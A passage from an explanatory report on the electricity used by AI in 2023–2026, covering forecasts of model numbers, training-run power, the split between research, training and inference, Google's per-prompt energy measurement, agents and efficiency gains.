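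| End of year | Epoch AI, median | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | about 30 | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | not given | 81 (45–148) |
| 2029 | 235 | not given |

Early counts were close to the forecasts. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24. It gives 45 for the end of 2025, and the mid-2025 count of 33 is about halfway between the two forecasts. The mid-2025 list has only two models with numerical estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

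That list stops in mid-2025, so the 2026 forecasts have not been tested directly. A new count would also be less reliable than the old one, because several leading developers no longer disclose the parameter counts, training data sizes and training times that the better estimates rely on.

Two indirect tests suggest that the median forecasts are somewhat high. The number of notable models has been flat instead of growing by 18% a year. Starting from Stanford HAI's 119 in 2023, 18% growth would have meant about 166 in 2025, far more than the published count of 95 or the adjusted figure of 112. The conservative scenario's increase of three or four a year would have meant about 126. Stanford HAI counts some models separately that Epoch AI's projection would merge, so only the trends are comparable. Late additions will raise the 2025 figure further, but they would have to raise the published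 count by three-quarters to match the median trend.

The supply of computing has also grown more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing available for AI grew at that rate, it would increase about sixfold in two years, compared with seventeenfold at the 4.1-fold annual growth they assumed. If it were divided among models in the same way, each model would be trained with a little over a third of the projected computing, and fewer would pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Stanford HAI puts the growth of total AI computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is closer to the assumption, but that period includes the surge of 2023.

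Slower growth in computing would affect electricity use much more than slower growth in the number of notable models, which would have little effect, because it would limit the size of the biggest training runs.

### Do more uses mean more models?

Forecasts based on notable models leave out the far more numerous ordinary ones. People usually argue that ordinary models will keep multiplying because every use has its own needs. A hospital, a law firm and a factory have different data, and they may want a model that works in their own language or runs on a small machine they already have. When Hugging Face passed one million models, its co-founder Clément Delangue argued that specialised models often do better than a single all-purpose one, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*.

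The opposing argument is that a general model can take on a new task without new training. A company that wanted to sort customer complaints in 2018 would have collected thousands of labelled examples and trained a classifier. Now it can describe the categories to a language model in a paragraph. The same model can also translate the complaints or draft replies. On this view, one training run replaces many, and the number of models could fall while the number of uses rises.

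The kinds of models people download have changed as the second argument predicts. Stanford HAI tracks downloads of the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face models each week. The share of these downloads that were models for classifying text or turning it into numbers for searching fell from 57% in 2022 to under 3% by 2025, while the share that were text generators rose from 11% to 42%. Many businesses also use general models that don't appear in such data, because companies such as OpenAI offer them only as an online service.

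Other download figures are less favourable to this view. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. This means that small models are still very widely used, but it doesn't contradict the recent shift towards text generators, because lifetime totals give a lot of weight to older models and an automated system may download the same small model thousands of times.

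Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints, which are papers posted before formal review, acknowledge using a large language model. Nearly as many do so as acknowledge specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. General models have clearly become common in a field with excellent specialised ones, but they may not have replaced many of them. A biologist can use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape and a language model to write the analysis code.

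The two arguments are compatible because fine-tuning takes little computing. A general model is also a good starting point for specialised ones, and the more capable it is, the less further training it needs. Developers added 180 to 210 derivatives of one model family, Qwen, each day during the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000 in all. That was roughly 8% of the net growth in Hugging Face's catalogue. Most likely, fewer people will train narrow models from scratch, while many more will adapt general ones. The number of models would then keep rising, but most of the new ones would take little computing to train.

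### A million fine-tunings and one large run

If people fine-tuned a million models in a year and each took 100 kWh, the total would be 0.1 TWh. One large training run that drew 100 megawatts for 90 days would use 0.216 TWh, more than twice as much.

A hundred kilowatt-hours is more than a small training job usually needs. At the efficiency of the Llama 2 run, it is enough for about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under the formula of six FLOP per parameter per token, that would train a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, about the length of a hundred novels, takes less than 1 kWh.

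The answer changes if the small runs become larger.

| Electricity per fine-tuning | Total for a million | Number of 100-megawatt, 90-day runs that use as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 0.001 TWh | 0.005 |
| 100 kWh | 0.1 TWh | 0.5 |
| 1,000 kWh | 1 TWh | 5 |
| 10,000 kWh | 10 TWh | 46 |

Some fine-tunings already match or exceed the last row of this table. The fine-tuned models in Wang and colleagues' sample emitted 8 tonnes each on average, or about 19,000 kWh at the carbon intensity of an average data centre in 2020. A million fine-tunings of that size would use 19 TWh. But the sample covers only popular models, and a few very large ones probably raised the average. Most of the million would be far smaller.

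Fifteen runs a year as large as the one in the example would use 3.2 TWh. Kumar and Manning expect about that many runs near the frontier, though most would be smaller than the largest. A million fine-tunings would have to average about 3,200 kWh each to use as much electricity, 32 times the original assumption. The largest runs are also growing, so that average would have to keep rising. A one-gigawatt run of the same length uses 2.16 TWh.

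Fine-tuning could still use a lot of electricity if it became more common and more intensive, for example if companies retrained their own models every week on everything their staff and customers had written. Ten million fine-tunings a year at 5,000 kWh each would use 50 TWh, about a tenth of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

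## 2023–2026: electricity for training, research and use

A 100-megawatt training run, like the one in the last example, was among the largest in the world at the start of 2025. But the final runs that produce released models use only a small part of AI's electricity. Developers use several times as much on experiments, and running the finished models probably uses more than the experiments and final runs combined.

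### How to estimate the power of a training run

Developers seldom publish how much power a run draws, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips:

power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × PUE

xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the chips alone account for 70 megawatts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, estimates that server overhead (the ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment around the AI chips) roughly doubles this to 140 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead add another 10 to 30%. The low end gives 154 megawatts, close to the site's actual peak capacity of about 150. GPT-4's training cluster drew 22 megawatts in early 2023, about a seventh as much.

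A training run's average power is lower than its peak. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured their chips' power several times a second while training OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of openly published language models. Each H100 chip drew just over 600 watts while working and little more than 100 watts whenever the run paused to save a copy of the model.

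For the next generation of these models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplied the measured chip power by 1.74 to include the rest of the server, and by a PUE of 1.2. By that method, a chip drawing 600 watts needs about 1,250 watts in total, and 100,000 such chips need about 125 megawatts. Grok 3's training may have lasted around 120 days, so it probably used about 0.36 TWh, or 0.43 TWh if the site ran at its full 150 megawatts throughout. Either figure is less than a thousandth of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

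### The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast

The power needed for the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year for 15 years. EPRI puts the growth at 2.1-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.3. The computing in these runs has grown about twice as fast, 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Power has grown more slowly because chips do more work per watt and because developers spread the work over more days:

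growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If computing grows fourfold in a year while runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, power grows 2.27-fold (4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4). EPRI and Epoch AI changed some of these inputs for their forecast to 2030.

| Yearly growth | Recent trend | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | 4.2-fold | 3.6- to 4.9-fold |
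| Efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of run | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Power | 2.2-fold | 2.2- to 2.9-fold |

The two recent figures for efficiency are improvements of 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips and 26% a year across a broader set of 47 graphics chips. The forecast's low value is their average, 33%. The high value adds a one-off doubling over five years because developers are moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but take less work to process. The actual gain may be smaller.

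Training runs have less room to get longer. Many large runs already last about 100 days, and a run longer than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later with better chips and algorithms and finished at the same time. Competition pushes developers to finish much sooner than that. The forecast therefore assumes that runs will lengthen more slowly, which is the main reason power grows faster than before in the forecast.

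EPRI and Epoch AI drew many random combinations of these inputs and got a central estimate of 2.6-fold growth a year. The largest run would then need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

Longer runs reduce the power needed at any moment, but they don't save electricity. Leaving run length out of the formula gives the growth in electricity per run, which is about threefold a year at the middle of the forecast's ranges (4.2 ÷ 1.42). If run length grew 15% a year, runs would last about 200 days by 2030. Training one model for 200 days would use 19 TWh at 4 GW or 77 TWh at 16 GW, equal to 4 to 16% of the electricity all the world's data centres used in 2025.

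The forecast treats its inputs as independent, but they may not be. If developers can't lengthen training runs further, they may accept slower growth in computing instead of building larger clusters. Better chips could also lead developers to use more computing, a rebound effect. EPRI acknowledges both problems and also gives a more cautious forecast that continues the past trend of 2.2-fold growth a year. Neither forecast accounts for how much power utilities can supply, and EPRI doubts whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030.

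Developers can get around some local power limits by splitting a training run across several sites, so that each needs a smaller grid connection. Google has trained a Gemini model across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. A split run uses at least as much electricity in total, because delays in sending data between distant sites make training less efficient. Splitting runs is more likely to raise total electricity use than to lower it, because it allows runs too large for any one site.

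### From 5 to 50 gigawatts in the United States

The same study estimates the power capacity of all AI data centres at 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. One basis for this figure is an estimate that AI servers used 15% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, an average of 7 GW. That implies about 10 GW of capacity if the equipment draws 70% of its maximum power. EPRI projects capacity to 2030 from this starting point in several ways.

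| Assumption | Yearly growth | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers expand production aggressively | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Installed Nvidia chips keep growing at the recent rate | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Large cloud companies' AI spending keeps growing at about the 2025 rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| AI spending grows as Bloomberg Intelligence expects | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

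The main result, more than 50 GW in the United States, therefore depends on several more years of very fast investment growth. If spending hardly grew, US capacity would still reach 30 GW, because companies would keep adding data centres at close to the current rate. If the equipment again drew 70% of its maximum power, 50 GW would use about 307 TWh a year, 1.6 times what all US data centres used in 2024.

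The figure of 100 GW for continued spending growth is hard to reproduce. If total capacity grew by 40% a year, it would reach only about 54 GW worldwide by 2030, but if the capacity added each year grew by 40%, starting from 14 GW in 2025, the total would exceed 160 GW. The projections that extend chip numbers and chip production don't have this problem.

Growth in 2025 was in line with the faster projections. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of that year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this was 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing. If OpenAI's chips were about as efficient as everyone else's, the world had 13 to 19 GW. The faster projections fall within that range, since a year's growth of 64 to 70% from 10 GW gives 16 or 17 GW.

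### The largest runs since the forecast

Published training runs have not kept up with the forecast. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4's is still the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, hardly more than Grok 3's. If training compute had kept growing 4.2-fold a year after Grok 3's release in February 2025, the largest run would have been more than ten times that size by the end of 2026.

Secrecy may explain much of the gap, but at least one developer, OpenAI, chose a smaller final run, using less computing for GPT-5's than for GPT-4.5's. It put more effort into the training that comes after a model has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably still took more computing in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected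 OpenAI to return to larger final runs with GPT-6.

Companies have built sites large enough for the training runs in the forecast. Growth of 2.6-fold a year from 100 MW in early 2025 gives roughly 600 MW by the end of 2026. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,100 MW, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the world's largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company can use such a site for many smaller jobs, though, so its capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a run there.

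### Experiments use more than final runs

OpenAI's spending in 2024 gives the clearest breakdown for a leading developer. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates.

| OpenAI's computing, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last few months of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

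Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price of renting each chip. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle, such as 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about $370 million for this one model, which is most of the $0.5 billion.

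Smaller companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate from the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers that final runs took 12% of research and development computing at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but much of it comes from an uncertain estimate for one family of video models. Without those models, its share is at least 12%, about the same as Z.ai's.

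These are shares of spending, but Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute measured electricity. For the earlier OLMo models, 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the final runs used 913 MWh. Development therefore used about half as much electricity as final training, or about a third of the combined total.

Developing Olmo 3, released in 2025, used far more electricity than the final runs. The family has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in an ordinary version and a reasoning version, which writes out many intermediate steps before answering. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the whole project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Dividing their emissions figures by the carbon intensity they assumed gives this breakdown.

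| Olmo 3 | Electricity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1.9 GWh | 16% |
| Experiments and failed runs | 8.3 GWh | 68% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 2.0 GWh | 17% |

Development took 82% of the chip-hours, excluding synthetic data, which the team generated on a different type of chip. Morrison and colleagues compare this with "about 50%" for the earlier models, but that figure was the ratio of development to final training. Development's share of the earlier models' chip-hours was about 41%, so the increase is larger than their comparison suggests.

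They attribute the increase to the number of training stages. A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then on selected data, then on example answers, and finally on tasks that a program can check. Each stage has its own settings and data to test. Development used 68.5% of the chip-hours in the initial text training but more than 91% in the stages that turn the model into an assistant. The share was higher in these later stages because each final run is short and the team tried many alternatives.

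The Allen Institute's entire Olmo 3 project used only about 3% as much electricity as the final run of Grok 3, a commercial model. But in both the measurements from this project and the financial estimates for three companies, final runs are a small minority of the computing used to develop models.

### How much goes to inference

Within weeks, a model can use more electricity answering requests than it used in training. Morrison and colleagues calculate that OLMo 2 7B, a small model, would have to answer between 1 billion and 21 billion requests to use as much electricity as its final training run did, depending on how many requests the chip handles at once. If a billion people, roughly the number who use OpenAI's products, each sent it one request a day, it would reach 21 billion in three weeks.

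Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that inference grew from about a quarter of OpenAI's computing in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, with the rest going to research and development. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025. If about $9 billion of that went to research and development, the other $7 billion went to inference, nearly four times as much as in 2024. Research spending also rose, by 80%.

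OpenAI's power capacity tripled that year, from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. At an average capacity of about 1.2 GW, it would have used 7 to 11 TWh, depending on how heavily it used its equipment. That is around 2% of the electricity used by the world's data centres.

The split at OpenAI can't simply be applied to all AI. According to Epoch AI, the five best-equipped frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest goes to systems such as open models, AI for images, robotics and biology, and software that chooses posts and advertisements on social media. Many of these need frequent inference and only modest training. Facebook, for instance, reported in 2022 that 70% of its AI power capacity went to inference.

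These figures give a rough world average. If the five frontier developers use 45% of AI computing and devote half of it to research and training, while everyone else devotes 30%, as Facebook did in 2022, then research and training take 39% of the total (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.3) and inference takes 61%. Smith and colleagues assumed a similar share for US AI servers in 2024, with 35% for training. In 2025 Epoch AI described AI power as split about equally between training, experiments and inference, which would put inference at about a third. That fits OpenAI in 2024 better than the whole industry.

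### Will inference outgrow training?

In theory, developers have reason to balance computing between training and use, because a model can give better answers if it is trained for longer or does more computing for each answer. If nearly all the computing goes to one of these, moving some to the other improves the answers more than leaving it where it is. In a simplified model of this choice, which EPRI cites, Epoch AI researchers found that a developer should use about the same amount of computing for training as for answering. More use of AI also strengthens Patterson and colleagues' case for putting more energy into training to get a model that uses less energy to run.

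Use would take a larger share of the electricity if training stopped growing while use continued to rise. Training has kept up with rapidly growing use because each new generation of models has taken much more computing to train than the one before. Developers may run out of money, power or useful data for larger training runs while people are still finding new uses for the models.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be rising much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Epoch AI links this to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and have to keep long records of their work in memory. In November 2026, it estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. This doesn't imply a 4.6-fold rise in electricity use, because part of the growth comes from chips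 with better memory and faster connections.

Market researchers mostly expect inference to overtake training, but they disagree about when. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) says this happened in 2025, when inference made up 58.6% of spending on the two services, up from 26.1% in 2022. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* expects inference to make up more than half of AI computing by 2030. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) puts the crossover as late as 2033 and forecasts more than 45 GW for inference and more than 35 GW for training in 2035.

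The forecasts disagree partly because they measure different things. Futurum counts money that customers pay for services, and most companies that use AI pay to run models rather than to train them. ABI counts capacity in cloud data centres, including what companies use for fine-tuning. None of these forecasts measures electricity. A falling share for training wouldn't mean that training uses less. Futurum forecasts that training's share will drop from 41% to 28% between 2025 and 2030, while spending on it rises 2.6-fold.

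However, the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the rest of the industry, and they probably use a larger share of it for research than a typical AI company does. If their part of the world's AI computing grows, research and training could hold their share for some years even as inference grows inside each company. Epoch AI considered it unclear in 2025 how the split would change, and it still seems unclear. The best guess is that inference already uses more electricity than training and research worldwide, and that its lead will grow slowly.

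### Where training and inference overlap

Training and use are hard to separate for reasoning models, because much of their training consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, using the same computation as when it answers a user. A program checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

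Morrison and colleagues found that, for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, generating attempts used 87% of the electricity in the stages specific to that version. Attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that adjusted the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts. The stages specific to the reasoning version used 17 times as much electricity as the equivalent stages for the ordinary version.

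They still used only 98 MWh, compared with about 1,500 MWh for the initial training of the base model that both versions share. Reinforcement learning took a larger share of development, accounting for 17% of all chip-hours when experiments are included and synthetic data is excluded.

Synthetic data is another overlap between training and inference, since one model generates it and another learns from it. Olmo 3's synthetic data took 2.0 GWh, and adding the electricity for generating attempts brings the total to roughly 3.5 GWh. Over a quarter of the electricity for building Olmo 3 was therefore used for inference, none of it for customers. This electricity would count as inference in an estimate that sorts servers by type of computation, but probably as research in a company's accounts.

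The overlap will grow if agents do more of the research themselves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an April 2025 scenario about very rapid AI progress, describes how a leading company might divide its computing in 2027: 35% for experiments, 20% for synthetic data, 5 to 10% for running the AI researchers, and most of the rest for training runs and outside customers. This is a scenario rather than evidence, but at such a company inference could account for most of the computing while most of the electricity still went to developing new models.

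Separating inference for customers from inference for research helps explain total electricity use because the two grow for different reasons. Customer inference grows when people and companies use AI more, while research inference grows when developers decide to spend more on the next model.

### If the number of models doubled

The effect on electricity depends on which models doubled in number and whether developers repeated the experiments behind them. On the rough figures above, research and training use 39% of AI electricity, and final training runs use 10 to 23% of that. If AI accounts for 31% of data-centre electricity, as Gartner estimates for AI servers in 2026, final runs use 1 to 3% of all data-centre electricity. Of the 485 TWh data centres used in 2025, that would be 6 to 13 TWh, or about as much as 15 to 35 runs the size of Grok 3's.

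| What doubles | Extra electricity per year |
|---|---|
| A million small fine-tunings, at 100 kWh each | 0.1 TWh |
| All final runs, with no extra experiments | 6–13 TWh |
| All final runs and all the research behind them | about 59 TWh |

Even the largest increase is 12% of data-centre electricity use, less than the 17% by which that use grew in 2025. The middle case is probably closer to what would happen if companies released twice as many versions of models they already knew how to build. If twice as many companies each developed a frontier model independently, the increase would be nearer to 59 TWh.

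These figures hold only if developers have enough chips for the extra work, and in the short run they don't, because nearly all chips are already in use. EPRI points out that training clusters cost too much to leave idle, so companies give them other work when a run ends. With a fixed number of chips, a developer that trained twice as many models would have to make each run smaller or take computing away from other work, and total electricity use would barely change. It would rise only once companies had bought more chips and connected them to the grid.

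Doubling the number of models wouldn't by itself double the electricity used to serve customers. If the requests stayed the same, the main change would be how busy each server was. When Morrison and colleagues ran OLMo 2 7B on one chip, the same set of requests took seven times as much electricity at one request a second as at eight. Spreading users thinly over many models could therefore waste a lot of electricity, although the most popular services have enough traffic to keep their servers busy. A larger increase would need new uses, with more people making requests or agents doing more work for each request.

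## 2023–2026: what pushes total demand up and what holds it down

Electricity use rises whenever the amount of computing grows faster than the computing that each unit of electricity provides:

growth in electricity = growth in computing ÷ growth in computing per unit of electricity

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing, for example, grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while its power capacity tripled each year. Each unit of power capacity therefore provided about a third more computing than a year earlier (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33), but OpenAI still needed nine times as much capacity after two years.

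### AI computing triples while efficiency improves by 40%

The same calculation works for the world's whole stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power tripled in 2025, and its chip data show that it has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

| Yearly growth in AI computing | Yearly growth in electricity at 40% better efficiency |
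|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (average since 2022) | 2.4-fold |
| 3-fold (2025) | 2.1-fold |
| 2.5-fold (recent growth in new capacity) | 1.8-fold |
| 1.4-fold | none |

The computing capacity that companies added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. That growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year. If it continues at this pace, growth in the total stock of computing capacity will gradually fall towards the same rate. Electricity use for AI would stop growing only if computing capacity grew by 40% a year or less.

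The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, less than the doubling this calculation suggests. AI-focused sites also contain ordinary servers, and the IEA and Epoch AI use different data on chip shipments, but it isn't clear that these differences explain the whole gap.

Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres in 2025 as 155 TWh, or 32% of all data-centre electricity. Their use grew by 50% that year, adding about 52 TWh, roughly three-quarters of the increase across all data centres. The earlier estimate, based on assumed shares, was lower, at half to two-thirds. All other data centres used 330 TWh, about 6% more than in 2024.

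### Chips, precision and algorithms

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) finds that leading AI chips have done 30 to 40% more work per watt each year over the past decade. The gains are uneven and gradually slowing because transistors are getting harder to shrink. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists two more obstacles: the difficulty of packing more power into the same space, and a theoretical minimum energy for computation.

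Chip designers still have other ways to save electricity. Moving data between processors and memory takes a growing share of the energy, so designers are stacking memory on top of processors. This shortens the distance but makes the chip harder to cool. They are also replacing some electrical connections with optical ones. The first optical switches for links between server racks are entering production, and the IEA expects optical links between individual chips to follow from about 2027 or 2028. The electricity savings across a whole data centre are uncertain.

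Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers lowers the precision of the arithmetic and can roughly double the work done per watt, as in EPRI's higher efficiency forecast. Developers may be able to repeat the step with 4-bit numbers, but they will soon run out of bits to remove.

Sparse models, such as the mixture-of-experts model GLaM, use only some of their parameters for each token. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving in computation and data transfer at 10 to 100 times. That range is generous because it compares a sparse model with running all of the same model's parameters, whereas a developer who wasn't using a sparse design would have built a smaller model. GLaM used about a twelfth of its own parameters for each token, but about half as many as GPT-3 used. Its saving over a real alternative was therefore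 closer to twofold than twelvefold, although GLaM was also the better model.

Developers also use large models to train small ones, a method called distillation. Google made its Gemini Flash models this way. The small model needs less computing for each answer, and on many narrow tasks it does as well as an older model several times its size.

Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. A study of prices for openly available models found about a threefold improvement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold. The estimates don't measure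 quite the same thing, since Epoch AI's covers training and the price study covers the use of models.

A threefold gain from algorithms and a 1.4-fold gain from chips together made AI 4.2 times as energy-efficient each year. If model quality and usage had stayed the same, AI's electricity use would have fallen by about three-quarters each year. Instead, companies tripled their computing in 2025 and used these gains to make and run better models.

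Finally, companies have become better at keeping chips busy. Batching lets a chip answer several requests at once, so it doesn't fetch the model's parameters from memory separately for each one. Caching stores intermediate results so the chip doesn't recompute them for every new token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which is quicker than producing them one by one.

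### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

Earlier studies of electricity per request mostly ran open models on test machines, and their results depended heavily on test conditions. Two methods gave about 0.3 and 1.7 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. Elsworth and colleagues, including David Patterson, who co-wrote the 2022 prediction, instead measured electricity use on the machines that answer the public's requests to Google's Gemini assistant.

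In May 2025, the median text prompt to Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh, enough to run a television for about nine seconds. To estimate this, Google's researchers identified every model involved, including small ones that sort requests or rank answers, and the machines that ran them. They recorded how much power each machine drew and how long it worked and stood idle. They then added cooling and other overhead and divided the total electricity by the number of prompts.

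| Part of the system | Electricity per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

Counting only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. The full figure is still lower than many earlier estimates. It is close to the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for an average ChatGPT request, although he didn't explain what his figure included.

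Google's figure leaves out training, data storage, the user's device and its internet connection. It also covers only text, not images or video. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy for developing the model.

To get the median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this measure because a small number of long or inefficient requests use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. The median is sensible for describing a typical request, but multiplying it by the number of prompts will underestimate Gemini's total electricity use, because the total includes those high-energy requests.

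The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. The median prompt must therefore have used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than twice a well-known 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT. Google seems to have started from an inefficient service, so it probably can't repeat a fall of that size every year. The median can also drop sharply if Google moves the middle prompt from a large model to a small one.

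The IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than any energy technology has improved before. At the rates above, improvements in chips and algorithms together account for a factor of about four. The remaining factor of two or three would come from smaller models, lower precision and busier machines.

### Simple text requests use very little of the total

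The IEA calculated how much electricity AI models would use if people sent them 10 billion requests a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches and four times ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. At 1 Wh per request, a high estimate, the total would be about 3.6 TWh a year. AI-focused data centres used more than 40 times that much in 2025.

Training, research and older uses such as choosing posts and advertisements explain part of the difference. But these companies are also building for different uses of AI in the future. Kauf (2026) points out in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, that today's data-centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. If chatbots remained the main use, companies would have little reason to build so much more capacity.

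The number of users has been an important source of growth, but it can't keep rising at the same rate. ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The IEA reports that the number of active users at major AI companies tripled in a year. At that rate, ChatGPT would have more users than there are people in the world in about two years.

Electricity per request has no such limit. Generating a high-resolution image can take ten times as much electricity as generating a short text answer, and a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much. Our World in Data cites Epoch AI estimates of 2.5 Wh for a request with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh for one with 75,000 words. Reasoning models also use more, and some generate several solutions before selecting one.

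Agents combine these features. An agent plans a task, uses other software, reads the results and checks its work, and each step requires another request to the model. The IEA estimates that a moderate agent task uses about 1.1 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with it. The higher figure is about 200 times the energy used by Google's median prompt.

The 50 Wh figure is a rough estimate. The IEA assumed four to six requests to an open model and scaled up a benchmark that counts only the AI chips' electricity. Elsworth and colleagues point out that this benchmark handles one request at a time, which overstates the electricity each request would use on a busy service. But an agent that spends hours writing software makes far more than six requests.

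Even a small shift towards such tasks would greatly increase the average electricity used per request. If one request in twenty became a 50 Wh agent task and the others stayed at 0.24 Wh, the average would rise to 2.7 Wh, more than eleven times as much, cancelling a year's tenfold improvement. If people ran 8.5 billion of these 50 Wh tasks a day, roughly one for every person on Earth, the tasks would use as much electricity as all AI-focused data centres did in 2025.

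Agents also make computing use depend less on human attention. A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, but can run many agents at once, even overnight. The IEA adds that competition encourages companies to use a more capable model than a request needs. Matching the model's size to the task could save a lot of electricity, but a company that does so risks giving worse answers than its rivals.

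### The rebound effect and Jevons' paradox

Efficiency gains may increase electricity use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines had increased Britain's coal use by making coal power cheap enough for new purposes. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his response to the idea that efficiency reduces consumption: "the very contrary is the truth".

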